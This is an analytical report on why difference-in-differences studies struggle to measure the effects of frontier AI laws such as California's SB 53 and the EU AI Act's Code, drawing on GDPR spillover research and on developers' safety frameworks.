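The condition is most useful when there are many groups. *Efficient difference-in-differences estimation under partial interference with incremental propensity score policies* (2026), for example, develops estimates whose accuracy depends on the number of groups growing while each group stays small. When the same few developers serve every American state, all the states form one group. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2024), in *Lecture 4*, advises researchers to look for isolated units such as separate villages or pairs of roommates.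 He warns that researchers with a single network need strong assumptions about which units are independent enough to serve as controls.

Researchers express such assumptions as an exposure mapping. *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference* (Aronow and Samii, 2013) defines this as a function that takes the full list of who received the treatment and a unit's own traits, and returns that unit's exposure. A student's exposure to an anti-bullying programme at school might be "took part", "has a friend who took part" or "neither". The researcher then compares students with different exposures.

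The mapping has to be correct, meaning that a unit has the same outcome under any two lists that give it the same exposure. If it matters which friend took part, the three categories above are too coarse. A researcher could avoid this mistake by giving every unit a separate exposure for every possible list, but then no two units would be comparable and there would be no average effect to estimate. Aronow and Samii conclude that researchers must use their knowledge of the subject to choose a level of detail in between.

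For frontier AI, one sensible exposure mapping would be the share of a state's frontier model use that comes from developers bound by a safety rule somewhere. Such rules already bind the largest developers, so exposure would be close to 100 percent in Nevada, Texas and Maine, and the researcher would have no unexposed state.

Celli and colleagues find that when every unit is exposed to spillovers and the researcher knows how much, a comparison with controls can recover at most the direct effect among units with equal exposure. When the researcher does not know the exposures, the comparison cannot recover any of the effects defined in their paper.

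### Corrections based on distance

The usual remedy for spillovers is to use controls farther away. Butts gives the conditions under which this works. The policy must have no effect beyond some distance, and there must be untreated units beyond it. These units must also have been on the same trend as the treated ones. The researcher needs to know where the spillover ends, but not how it fades with distance.

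The choice of controls can change the estimated effect of a policy. Empowerment Zones were a federal programme that gave businesses incentives to locate in poor American neighbourhoods. One study compared the zones with neighbourhoods that had qualified and applied but were not selected, most of them far away, and found significant reductions in poverty. Another used neighbourhoods within 1,000 feet of a zone as controls and found no statistically significant effect. Butts shows that positive spillovers onto the nearby neighbourhoods would explain the disagreement. However, distant controls may already have been on a different trend before the programme began.

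Butts's method works with distance along a supply chain or a social network as well as geographic distance, provided that the researcher can identify every affected unit. But he warns that it may fail when a shock spreads through the whole economy, as when changes in New York affect San Francisco.

If a researcher dropped Nevada because it borders California and used Maine instead, the new control group would be just as contaminated, because a frontier model reaches Maine as easily as Nevada. Distance between companies is a more promising measure, because a developer that no rule binds may be far from OpenAI in the ways that matter for spillovers, but using it would mean comparing companies instead of states.

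Comparisons by distance can also miss a spillover that reaches every unit equally. To measure how far a spillover extends, researchers often divide the untreated units into rings, such as 0 to 20, 20 to 40 and 40 to 60 miles from the treated area, and compare each ring with units farther out. If a developer's new testing practice raised the share of tested models by 30 percentage points in every state, all the rings would show the same increase as the units farther out, and each estimated spillover would be zero. The researcher might then conclude that the policy had not affected the controls.

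### Corrections based on timing or a third comparison

When places adopt a policy at different times, those that have not yet adopted it can serve as controls for those that have. Fiorini and colleagues show how spillovers undermine this design, using an example in which some units adopt a policy in the second period, others in the third and the rest never. The early adopters may already affect all the other units in the second period, which would leave no valid control.

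Fiorini and colleagues recover the direct effect by adding two conditions. Some units that never adopt must receive no spillovers, and a unit that adopts must stop receiving them. Their example is villages building water treatment plants along a river. A village at the top of the river gets no benefit from plants downstream, so it is a clean control. A village at the bottom benefits from plants upstream until it builds its own, after which only its own plant matters.

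Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of the village at the top of the river. The other condition is also doubtful, because a developer already bound by California's law may still change its practices there in response to a new EU demand.

Early spillovers also distort the starting point for later adopters. Suppose half of A's effect has reached B, so evaluators test 65 percent of B's models. B then passes the same law and its share rises to 80 percent, with no further change in the trend. A before-and-after study of B's law would estimate its effect at 15 points, although the law would have added 30 if B had acted alone. Tagawa (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*, deals with this problem by measuring from a date when nobody had the policy or was exposed to it.

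Tagawa also allows control units to receive spillovers, as long as some have the same exposure that the treated units would have had in the counterfactual. In an application to American community health centres, which opened in different counties at different times, the controls for the total effect were counties more than 75 miles from any centre. To estimate the total effect of frontier rules compared with no rules anywhere, the method would still need places with no exposure.

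Researchers sometimes add a third comparison instead, such as subtracting the gap between large and small developers in Nevada from the same gap in California. De Nicolò, Biondi and Mazzocchi (2026) show in *Three's a crowd* that this triple difference does not remove the bias when spillovers reach one of the comparison groups. They studied a special economic zone in Campania, Italy, that gave tax credits to firms in selected industries. The zone raised employment by about 6.8 percent in those firms and by 3.8 percent in other local industries. A standard triple difference underestimated the effect because it subtracted part of the gain in the other industries.

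De Nicolò and colleagues propose a corrected version, but it relies on a comparison region that the policy does not affect at all, for which they used part of Sicily. With frontier AI, the policy also affects the comparison region. If testing rises by 40 points among large developers and by 10 among small ones, in both California and Nevada, the triple difference is (40 − 10) − (40 − 10), which is zero.

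Forecasting requires no control group. Celli and colleagues use each unit's own history to predict what it would have done without the policy, then compare the prediction with what happened. In the testing example with s = 0.5, a good forecast would be 50 percent for both places. Subtracting it from the observed 80 and 65 percent gives effects of 30 and 15 points, which average 22.5.

This works only if companies did not change their behaviour in anticipation, nothing else disrupted the old pattern, and the past contains enough information to predict the future. Celli and colleagues think these conditions are easier to meet over short periods. They are hard to meet for frontier developers, who released few models before the rules began and had already signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. A forecast would have to separate the effect of the new laws from the effects of everything else changing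 the industry at the time.

### Many rows, few observations

In 1888 the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a paper comparing customs of marriage and descent across hundreds of societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of the societies were independent. If several had borrowed a custom from one another or inherited it from a common ancestor, they were partly copies of one case. Researchers in comparative politics face the same difficulty, which they call Galton's problem, because governments copy one another's policies.

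Anthropologists later tried to reduce the problem by choosing societies with few historical ties. George Murdock and Douglas White assembled a standard sample of 186 cultures, most of them from different clusters of related societies. This is much like choosing controls that a spillover doesn't reach, and it requires enough separate cases.

Frontier AI has two versions of Galton's problem. First, New York and Illinois modelled their laws on California's, so the three laws are not independent experiments. Second, when OpenAI sells one model in all fifty states, observations from those states reflect a single decision by OpenAI rather than a practice that spread from one state to another.

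Suppose a researcher records the testing practices of five developers in fifty states. The dataset has 250 rows, but if each developer does the same thing everywhere, it contains only five independent observations. Treating the rows as independent would understate the standard error of the average by a factor of about seven (the square root of 50). More generally, if r is the correlation between rows from the same developer, the true variance of the average is 1 + 49r times the variance calculated as if the rows were independent.

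Researchers can account for correlation between rows from the same developer by grouping those rows when they calculate standard errors, although five groups are too few for the usual formulas to be reliable. But grouping corrects only the standard errors, not the bias from spillovers. If each developer's practice is identical in California and Nevada, the difference between the states is exactly zero for every developer, which would look like very precise evidence that the law had no effect.

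### Practices and harms

So far the outcome has been a practice, such as testing. Legislators care about practices because they want to prevent harm, and harm can cross a border even when a practice does not. Suppose a developer adds a safeguard against biological weapons in California but not in Nevada. Someone in Nevada could use the unprotected model to help create a pathogen that then spreads to California. The safeguard would differ completely between the two states (s = 0), but people in both would be at risk.

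Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before the law such a catastrophe has a 2 percent chance of starting in each state each year, and that it harms both states wherever it starts. Each state then faces a yearly risk of about 4 percent. The law halves the chance of one starting in California, so the risk to each state falls to about 3 percent. Difference-in-differences gives an estimated effect of (3 − 4) − (3 − 4), or zero, although the law has cut the risk to each state by a quarter.

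A researcher could partly solve this by recording where a harmful use of a model began instead of where people suffered from it. In the example, the risk from uses that begin in California falls from 2 to 1 percent while Nevada's stays at 2 percent, so the comparison shows the law's effect again. This fails when the developer uses the same safeguards in both states, because the risk then falls equally in both.

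Catastrophes are also too rare for such a comparison. A state with a 2 percent chance of catastrophe each year would go fifty years on average between them, so researchers will mostly have to study practices such as testing instead. They would need separate evidence that these practices reduce the risk.

### Three ways to get a difference of zero

A difference of zero between California and Nevada could mean that the law had no effect, that it had the same effect in both states, or that it required what companies were already doing. The testing example shows how the underlying data would differ in each case.

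| What the law did | A before and after | B before and after | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 40% → 50% | 40% → 50% | 0 |
| Raised testing equally everywhere | 40% → 80% | 40% → 80% | 0 |
| Wrote down existing practice | 80% → 90% | 80% → 90% | 0 |

The difference between places doesn't help to choose among these explanations, but the level in each place and the dates of any changes do. A jump in both places soon after the law passed would be evidence of an equal effect everywhere, provided that nothing else happened at the same time. That condition is hard to meet for frontier developers, because the EU's duties had applied to the same companies for only five months when California's law took effect.

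High levels of testing before the law suggest that the law codified existing practice. CSIS found that bills mirroring what companies already did tended to become law, which supports this explanation. But companies may also have started testing early because they expected a law. In that case the law, or the threat of it, caused part of the 80 percent, and a study that began when the law took effect would miss it.

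A law that only requires what companies already do can still have an effect later. Without the law, companies under pressure from a competitor might have cut testing from 80 to 60 percent. If California's law keeps them testing at 80 percent everywhere, its effect is 20 points in both states, even though the testing rate hasn't changed in either.

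## Contaminated control groups in studies of European privacy law

Economists who study the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) have had to deal with contaminated control groups for years. The EU passed the regulation in April 2016, and it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to have a legal basis, often the person's consent, to process personal data, and fines can reach €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is greater. Much of the research concerns websites, because there are many of them, they serve visitors in many countries, and anyone can load a page and record which advertising and analytics companies it contacts. As a result, the GDPR is the best-measured example of a European rule with effects abroad.

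*Economic research on privacy regulation* (Johnson, 2023), a review of this research, identifies the lack of a suitable control group as one of three main problems. The GDPR took effect in every EU country at once in May 2018, so researchers could not compare early adopters with late ones. An economic shock that hit only Europe after that date would look like an effect of the law. Countries outside Europe are also poor controls, because a Canadian shop that ships to EU customers has to comply with the GDPR, and an international company may choose single global compliance. The other two problems are that companies complied unevenly and that the GDPR reduced the data available for measuring its effects.

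Some researchers looked for controls that a spillover was unlikely to reach. One team that Johnson describes used travel websites, because these have separate versions for each country. Another compared technology start-ups in the EU with American ones and found that the number of EU venture deals fell by 26 percent. That comparison could overstate the law's effect if investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, or understate it if the law also deterred them from investing in American start-ups with European customers. Other researchers used no foreign control and compared European hospitals that depended heavily on data with those that depended on it less.

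### Two controls for the same websites

*Regulating Privacy Online* (Goldberg, Johnson and Shriver, 2024) compared the same European users with two control groups, so its results show how much the choice of control group matters. The data covered 1,084 online firms and came from Adobe's analytics service, which companies use to count pageviews and sales on their websites. The revenue figures came from 353 e-commerce sites.

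Goldberg and colleagues preferred to use the same websites a year earlier as a control. They measured how EU users' activity changed after late May 2018 and subtracted the change at the same time of year in 2017. Enforcement in 2018 could not have affected the 2017 data, but this control does not account for anything else that made 2018 different. The alternative was North American users of the same websites in 2018, who would have been exposed to any shock common to both continents. The researchers expected contamination in this group, because a company that changed its site for Europeans might also have changed it for North Americans.

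They combined the two controls in a triple difference, which subtracts the North American change between 2017 and 2018 from the European one. They also built a synthetic control, a weighted mix of the 2017 websites that closely tracked the 2018 average before the GDPR.

| Control | Pageviews | Revenue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same websites in 2017 (preferred) | −11.7% | −13.3% |
| North American users in 2018 | −8.1% | −5.6% |
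| Triple difference | −5.4% | −13.9% |
| Synthetic control from 2017 websites | −8.7% | −1.4% |

If the preferred control is right, a researcher who had only the North American control would miss 3.6 of the 11.7 points by which pageviews fell (31 percent of the effect) and 7.7 of the 13.3 points by which revenue fell (58 percent). Goldberg and colleagues take the smaller estimates from the North American control as evidence of spillovers onto North American traffic.

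For revenue, however, the triple difference suggests that seasonality explains the missing 58 percent more than contamination does. Even in 2017, European revenue rose by about 10 percent relative to North American revenue in the weeks after late May. The simple comparison with North America does not adjust for this seasonal rise, so it misses much of the fall in 2018. The triple difference removes the seasonal rise and gives a fall of 13.9 percent, slightly more than the preferred estimate. Relative to its own path in 2017, North American revenue rose by about 3 percent, which is not statistically different from zero.

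Pageviews are a better candidate for a spillover. Among North American users, they fell by about 6.5 percent relative to the 2017 pattern, a statistically significant drop. In the bias formula, T is a fall of 11.7 percent and U is a fall of 6.5 percent, and the triple difference is close to T − U, as expected. If the whole North American fall was a spillover, the GDPR's effect on pageviews there was more than half as large as its effect in Europe.

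A shock common to both continents would produce the same figures. If something unrelated to the GDPR reduced pageviews by 6.5 percent everywhere in the summer of 2018, the law's true effect would be the 5.4 percent in the triple difference, and the preferred estimate would be about twice the true effect. Goldberg and colleagues ran placebo tests using eight earlier dates in 2018 as the GDPR's start date and found no similar falls. This is evidence against a decline that was already under way, but the tests would not detect a shock that arrived at the same time as the GDPR. The revenue figures do not settle the matter either, because North American revenue might have fallen under either explanation, and the estimate is too imprecise to exclude a fall of about 5 percent.

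The synthetic control also uses data from 2017, so spillovers cannot explain why its estimate for pageviews is 3 points smaller than the preferred one. Reweighting an uncontaminated control group changed the result almost as much as switching to a control group from another continent did. The synthetic estimate for revenue is weak evidence, because the prediction error was at least as large in 22.4 percent of placebo runs, which used groups of websites that the GDPR had not affected. For pageviews, the figure was 0.2 percent.

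All these figures describe what Adobe recorded. If a visitor refuses consent, Adobe may not count the visit, so recorded pageviews can fall when actual pageviews do not. Goldberg and colleagues estimated that the real fall in European pageviews was between zero and 8.1 percent. (The match with the North American estimate is a coincidence.) Refused consent could also explain some of the apparent spillover. If companies asked Americans for consent too, Adobe would have stopped recording some who were browsing as much as before.

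### Looking for contamination in larger samples

In *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Usage*, Miller, Skiera and Schmitt (2024) used estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb to track visits to 6,387 websites, enough to test their control group in several ways. The GDPR covers EU users on any site and all users of EU sites, so their controls were non-EU users on non-EU sites. Relative to these controls, weekly visits to the average site that the GDPR covered fell by 4.9 percent over the first three months and by 10.0 percent over 18 months.

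The most drastic test dropped every control site that had any EU visitors, leaving 597 of 1,701. The estimated fall grew from 3.0 to 5.5 percent at three months and from 13.0 to 25.0 percent at 18 months. (The 3.0 and 13.0 percent figures differ from the main results because the test used a simpler version of the model.) Taken at face value, these results mean that estimates using the original controls missed almost half of the effect. But sites without EU visitors differ from other sites in many ways, and Miller and colleagues do not treat the larger figures as the true effect.

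They found little contamination in their other tests. When they compared each site with its own previous year, as Goldberg and colleagues had done, the fall over 12 months was 9.8 percent, against 9.6 percent with the foreign controls. They also checked archived copies of 85 control sites and found that 94 percent had left their privacy notices and settings unchanged. Such copies would not show changes that weren't visible on the site.

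Miller and colleagues also found that control sites with more European visitors grew faster than the others, although contamination would predict a larger fall in visits there. Some users may have moved from EU sites to sites elsewhere, which would raise traffic in the control group and make the GDPR look more harmful than it was. The close agreement with the previous-year comparison suggests that any such movement was small or that voluntary compliance roughly offset it. The faster growth is still hard to reconcile with the result of the most drastic test. In a plain difference-in-differences, removing the fastest-growing controls would make the estimated loss smaller, but here it became larger. The makeup of the 597 sites probably explains part of that increase.

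Miller and colleagues compared European visits with other visits to the same site, for 1,104 non-EU sites that had both. European visits fell by 7.2 percent relative to the others at three months and by 12.5 percent at 18 months, slightly more than in the main analysis. One might expect contamination to be worst in this comparison, because the control group uses the same sites, and the result seems to contradict the North American pageviews in the Adobe data. Differences in how the services count may explain some of the discrepancy. SimilarWeb relies largely on a panel of users and tries to allow for people who refuse consent, so a consent notice for Americans could lower Adobe's count of American pageviews without changing SimilarWeb's estimate of American visits.

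*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (2024) counted trackers, the pieces of third-party code that record what visitors do on a website. Its main estimate was that the GDPR removed 3.9 trackers per publisher. A stricter comparison, between EU users on EU sites and American users on non-EU sites, gave an estimate of 2.9. If the GDPR had also reduced tracking in the control group, the stricter comparison should have given a larger estimate, so the result is not evidence of a spillover.

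### How far compliance travelled

In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022) followed 110,706 websites from May 2017 to November 2018. They counted the outside domains that each site contacted when its homepage loaded, rather than the site's visitors. They thought a valid control group would be hard to find, so they estimated how much each group of sites suddenly departed from its own trend when enforcement began.

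| Location of site and audience | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU site, EU audience | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU site, audience elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Site elsewhere, EU audience | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Site and audience elsewhere | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR does not legally apply to the sites in the last row, which made up more than 60 percent of the sample, yet they also cut back. A researcher who used them as controls for the sites in the first row would estimate a fall of 5.4 percent in outside domains and 7.3 percent in those that set cookies. These estimates would understate the effect by 29 or 30 percent, close to the figure for pageviews in the Adobe data. Some sites in the last row may have complied because companies outside the EU could not be sure at the time whether the law covered them.

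Without a control group, Peukert and colleagues could not fully rule out a common shock, and their data appear to contain one. The number of outside domains that set cookies dropped again in all four groups after October 2018, when Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that restricted tracking. The break in May is easier to attribute to the GDPR because it was largest where the law applied most clearly. However, it did not last in every group, and by November sites with no EU connection contacted far more outside domains than they had just before the GDPR.

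Frankenreiter (2022), in *Cost-Based California Effects*, found much less spillover. He collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019 and analysed the changes with software and by hand. Observers had taken Google's and Facebook's announcements that their new privacy protections would apply to everyone as proof of a Brussels effect. Many other American services rewrote their policies when the GDPR took effect, but only a small minority gave Americans the protection the GDPR requires. Most limited at least some of the new rights to Europeans. Frankenreiter also doubts that the minority treated everyone alike to avoid the cost of differentiation. Companies might instead do so to attract customers who value privacy or to present themselves as ethical.

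In the most recent study, *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026), Yu, Yin and Zimmeck visited 525 globally popular websites in January 2025 from servers in ten countries. Of the 420 sites that loaded in all ten, 119 (28 percent) showed a cookie banner in every country, 97 showed none anywhere, and 68 showed one only in Germany and Spain, the two EU countries in the study. About 73 percent of the sites had a banner in Germany and Spain, compared with 37 to 46 percent in each of the other countries. *Exploring the Cookieverse* (2023) had found a similar divide among the 10,000 most popular sites, with banners on about 47 percent in the EU and less than 30 percent elsewhere.

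The difference in tracking was larger. The same sites averaged 4.8 tracker connections when Yu and colleagues visited from the EU and 9.7 when they visited from elsewhere. They conclude that EU law has had a moderate Brussels effect on banners but acts mainly as a "Brussels shield", which protects people in the EU and does little for anyone else. But their data come from a single month and cannot show what tracking outside the EU would have been without the GDPR.

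### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things, some of which are easier than others for a site to vary by visitor. A company can easily add a section for Europeans to its privacy policy, and it has a reason to promise Americans no more than it must, since it may have to keep the promise. Frankenreiter's result therefore shows that legal rights mostly stayed in Europe. It is weaker evidence of how companies handle data, because a company can treat everyone's data the same way and still offer formal rights only to Europeans.

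Websites can also switch banners and trackers on or off for each visitor. Many buy software that looks up where the visitor is and applies the settings for that country. In the crawl by Yu and colleagues, almost 24 percent of site visits triggered a request to the location service of OneTrust, which sells such software. The cost of a second version (D) is then close to zero, so the decision depends on what the site would lose by using the strict version everywhere. That loss is large for tracking. Johnson cites research in which advertisements sold for about twice as much with an identifier that follows a user from site to site.

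A banner burdens a site much less if tracking continues when visitors ignore it. Yu and colleagues measured tracking on 36 sites, comparing visitors who ignored the banner with visitors who accepted it. Ignoring the banner cut tracker connections by 48.5 percent in Germany but only 21.1 percent in California. A researcher would therefore find far less EU influence in California by counting trackers than by counting banners.

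The removals that Peukert and colleagues observed in 2018 are harder to explain in this way, because a site could in principle have kept its third-party code for visitors from other continents. Timing may have mattered, since a company rushing to meet the May deadline could delete the code for everyone with a single edit and set up location-based software later. That would fit the faster rebound outside the EU. Miller and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that some spillovers onto non-EU users faded after the first months. If so, a control group can become less contaminated over time as companies learn to separate their markets.

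### What carries over to frontier AI

If companies also follow a European AI rule in the United States, a comparison with the United States should understate the rule's effect, just as the North American comparison probably understated the GDPR's effect on pageviews. This reasoning can fail for other kinds of spillover, such as the possible movement of users to non-EU websites.

Researchers can also borrow the method of comparing a unit with its own past, which doesn't require a place that the rule left untouched. In the privacy studies, this replaced the spillover problem with the common-shock problem. That trade-off is less attractive for studying a frontier developer, which has few past models, than for studying a website with years of weekly traffic figures.

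The GDPR changed what people did online and also reduced how much of it Adobe could record. AI transparency laws instead make more of a company's existing behaviour visible. If a developer was already assessing its models privately and SB 53 made it publish the results, the number of published assessments would rise even though the developer was doing no more testing than before. Goldberg and colleagues dealt with the equivalent problem by calculating the largest and smallest real effects compatible with their records, and a study of AI disclosures would need similar bounds.

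The loss of about 30 percent of the effect, seen in both the pageview and the outside-domain figures, does not carry over to AI because it comes from an industry in which a company can choose a different practice for every visitor. Developers cannot do this with training data or pre-release tests, so a comparison with a control group could miss nearly the whole effect of a law on those practices. For documents and product features, which developers can separate cheaply, contamination might be no worse than it was for websites. Siegmann and Anderljung also warn against relying on the GDPR as a model for AI, and tentatively attribute much of its de facto Brussels effect to features peculiar to data protection law.

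Frontier AI also has too few developers for the methods Miller and colleagues used. They could discard 1,104 control sites because Europeans visited them and still have 597 left. They could also sort sites into four groups by their share of European visitors and check that the typical loss grew with that share. The five large AI developers all sell in Europe, so a researcher who discarded the exposed ones would have none left.

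Privacy researchers could also directly observe companies treating their markets differently. Yu and colleagues loaded the same page in Berlin and Los Angeles and recorded the differences. The same comparison can show whether a chatbot lacks a feature in one country or refuses different requests there. But the developer tests for dangerous capabilities before users in either place open the chatbot, and comparing what they see would not show whether a European rule prompted those tests.

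## What developers' compliance documents show

Researchers cannot watch a frontier developer test a model before release, but they can read the developer's description of its tests in its safety framework. If a developer writes one framework for several regulators, and few of the clauses apply to only one jurisdiction, it probably follows much the same practice everywhere, because it would otherwise have to explain where the practice differs.

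### OpenAI's single framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the framework that SB 53 requires in California and the public summary of OpenAI's framework under the Code in the EU. It covers "frontier models as defined under the TFAIA" (another name for SB 53) and models with systemic risk as defined in the AI Act.

This clause covers models above either the EU's threshold or California's. Suppose OpenAI trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations and sells it in Europe and the United States. The model is above the EU's threshold but below California's, so the framework covers it only because of the EU rule. Through a de facto Brussels effect, customers in Nevada and California would get a model that had gone through OpenAI's risk assessment, although no American law required one.

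OpenAI combines the two laws' definitions of risk in the same way. It adds the Code's category of harmful manipulation, such as election interference, to the state laws' figures for deaths and damage.

Only a few clauses are specific to one jurisdiction. For models subject to the AI Act, but not for those that only California regulates, OpenAI promises to update its report on a model if it has reason to think that its grounds for accepting the model's risks no longer hold. It also promises to write and carry out a corrective plan if it finds that it has not followed the Code. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance with California's law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited for compliance with the Code. The Irish company's board oversees systemic risk "for EU purposes".

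The duty to update reports creates less of a difference between the EU and the United States than it seems to. OpenAI has to complete a new risk assessment before it updates a report for the EU, but the results would apply equally to the same model in Nevada. The Irish board could create a larger difference, because if it objected to a model, OpenAI might delay the European release and go ahead in the United States. OpenAI does not state whether the board can block a release.

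OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own policy on severe risks. When it announced the new framework, OpenAI (2026) called the older one the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI uses the two frameworks to separate legal duties from company policy, rather than Europe from America.

### Five other developers

Anthropic made the same division five months earlier, in December 2025, when it announced its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". Its older *Responsible Scaling Policy* remains voluntary. Anthropic explains in that policy that it will use separate documents where legal requirements exceed or differ from what the policy covers. The phrase "other regulatory requirements" does not specify a jurisdiction, so Anthropic could use the same framework for New York and Illinois.

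xAI has one framework, which it rewrote for a different regulator. It last updated xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect. There it stated that the framework complied with California's law, and it mentioned no European rule. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) took effect on 30 June, about a month before the EU began enforcement. This version cites the Code and does not mention California. One could read it as a European edition, but it has the same title as the December version and repeats many of its passages, so it is more likely a revision of a single framework.

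Microsoft names more laws than the other developers do. In its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which has the same title as OpenAI's document, Microsoft promises a first-stage assessment of any model that falls under frontier rules such as the EU AI Act, SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act. Because the EU has the lowest threshold, its threshold will usually determine which models Microsoft assesses. When Microsoft substantially retrains another company's model and does not know how much computation went into the original, it assesses the result if the retraining took more than a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations.

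Microsoft published this framework in February 2026, almost eleven months before New York's RAISE Act takes effect. A study that used 2026 as the "before" period would treat Microsoft as unaffected, although the company had already written the law into its procedures.

Microsoft also describes where its practice may vary. It assesses dangerous capabilities through one process, but handles risks that depend on local laws and norms, such as bias, in a broader programme. This fits the theory that companies will divide applications by market more readily than they divide model testing.

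Google did not write a separate compliance document. The sections on scope and risk management in version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, do not mention any law. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomes Google's approach, which it contrasts with Anthropic's and OpenAI's. The post also treats Google's description of its risk process as a guide to how the company meets some of its legal duties, though Google does not present it that way.

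Meta published version 2 of its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 8 April 2026, the same day as *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The framework's sections on scope and transparency refer only to "regulatory requirements" in general. However, Meta promises to give "relevant authorities", where appropriate, a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, which closely resembles a duty under Californian law.

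Meta, which refused to sign the Code, also promises to update its report on a model promptly if a change in circumstances alters the risk assessment, and it does not limit this promise to any jurisdiction. OpenAI, which signed the Code, makes a similar written promise only for models under the AI Act. A clause limited to one jurisdiction may show only that a company's lawyers were careful not to promise more than they had to.

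The table sorts the clauses by whether the company limits them to one place.

| Framework | Regimes named | Clauses with no territorial limit | Clauses for one jurisdiction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, May 2026 | SB 53; EU AI Act and Code | Risk categories, assessment before release, security of model weights, incident response | EU: updates to model reports when risks change; plan to correct breaches of the Code. Separate responsible companies for California and the EU |
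| Anthropic, December 2025 | SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements" | Risk categories, capability tiers, security of model weights, incident response | None in Anthropic's published descriptions |
| Google, April 2026 | None in the sections on scope and risk management | Capability tests before a new model's first external release, capability thresholds, safeguards | None in those sections |
| xAI, June 2026 | EU Code | Full risk assessment every year, conditions for release, security goal | None |
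| Meta, April 2026 | None in the sections on scope and transparency | Report with each frontier release, prompt updates, assessments of internal use | None in those sections |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | EU AI Act, SB 53, RAISE Act | Assessment of every model that any of these laws covers, repeated at least every six months | None in the sections on assessment |

Most entries in the third column show that the company doesn't say where a practice applies. OpenAI and xAI never promise to apply a practice worldwide. They describe what they do to a model before release, and readers have to infer that customers everywhere benefit. That inference is strong for tests but weaker for filters, because a company could turn off a filter in one country without contradicting its framework.

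Developers describe varying such safeguards by type of customer. According to its system card, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. xAI reserves the right to offer different features to consumers on mobile apps than to businesses.

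These companies could therefore use different safeguards in different countries. If they use the same filters everywhere, they must either expect to save or earn little by removing the filters where no law requires them, or have other reasons for keeping them.

### Harmful manipulation

Most of the risks in these frameworks appear in both the Code and SB 53, so a reader cannot tell which one led a developer to include them. Harmful manipulation is an exception because only the Code covers it, so if it appears in a framework also used to comply with California's law, the Code is a likely source.

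OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, included persuasion, a risk similar to manipulation, among its risk categories, but the April 2025 version did not. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), which compares developers' policies with the Code, uses the April 2025 version for OpenAI. In May 2026, OpenAI included manipulation in the document it wrote to satisfy regulators.

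Four other developers added the category at about the same time.

| Company | Document without harmful manipulation | Document with it | Signed the Code's safety chapter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Framework 2.0, February 2025 | Framework 3.0, September 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Framework, February 2025 | Framework, February 2026 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes |
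| xAI | Framework, December 2025 | Framework, June 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | Announcement of its compliance framework, December 2025 | Description of the same framework, July 2026 | Yes |
| Meta | Framework, April 2026 | None | No |

Google's dates come from Google DeepMind's published version history, and iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reports that version 3.0 was the first with thresholds for harmful manipulation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had capability thresholds only for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. The evidence for Anthropic is less direct. Its December announcement does not list manipulation among the risks its compliance framework covers, but the overview it last updated on 23 July 2026 does. Anthropic may have revised the framework in between, or it may have left manipulation out of the announcement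 even though the framework already covered it.

All five additions came after the Commission published the Code in July 2025 and before enforcement began in August 2026. Growing concern about persuasive AI could also explain the timing, as could companies copying Google, which moved first. But xAI attributes the term "harmful manipulation" to the Code in a footnote to its definition. Six months earlier, xAI wrote a framework for California alone that covered only malicious use and loss of control.

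xAI seems to have responded more to the enforcement date than to its own signature. METR notes that signatories of the safety chapter should have been complying with the Code since August 2025, but xAI's December framework still had no manipulation category. xAI added one only in the version that took effect a month before the Commission could impose fines. A researcher who dated the treatment from the signature would have found no effect on this part of the framework for most of a year.

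Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies with separate voluntary policies, both left manipulation out of those policies. Anthropic's has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and automated research, but manipulation appears only in the company's description of its compliance framework. OpenAI omitted manipulation from its 2025 policy and put it in the regulatory document. If the companies had added the category because they had become more worried about manipulation, one would expect it to appear in their voluntary policies too.

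Meta is the only one of the six companies that did not sign the Code, and the only one whose framework leaves manipulation out of its main risk areas. This pattern would be expected if signing the Code caused the others to add manipulation. But if one of the six had left it out at random, the chance of that company being Meta would still be one in six. A company that objected to the Code's demands may also have been less willing to adopt this category whether or not it signed. The pattern also can't show the effect of the AI Act, since the Act binds Meta too.

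OpenAI makes only modest commitments on manipulation. It has three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory". It estimates the probability and severity of the other three risks but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It also argues that many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, are best handled by monitoring how people use a model after release rather than by testing it beforehand.

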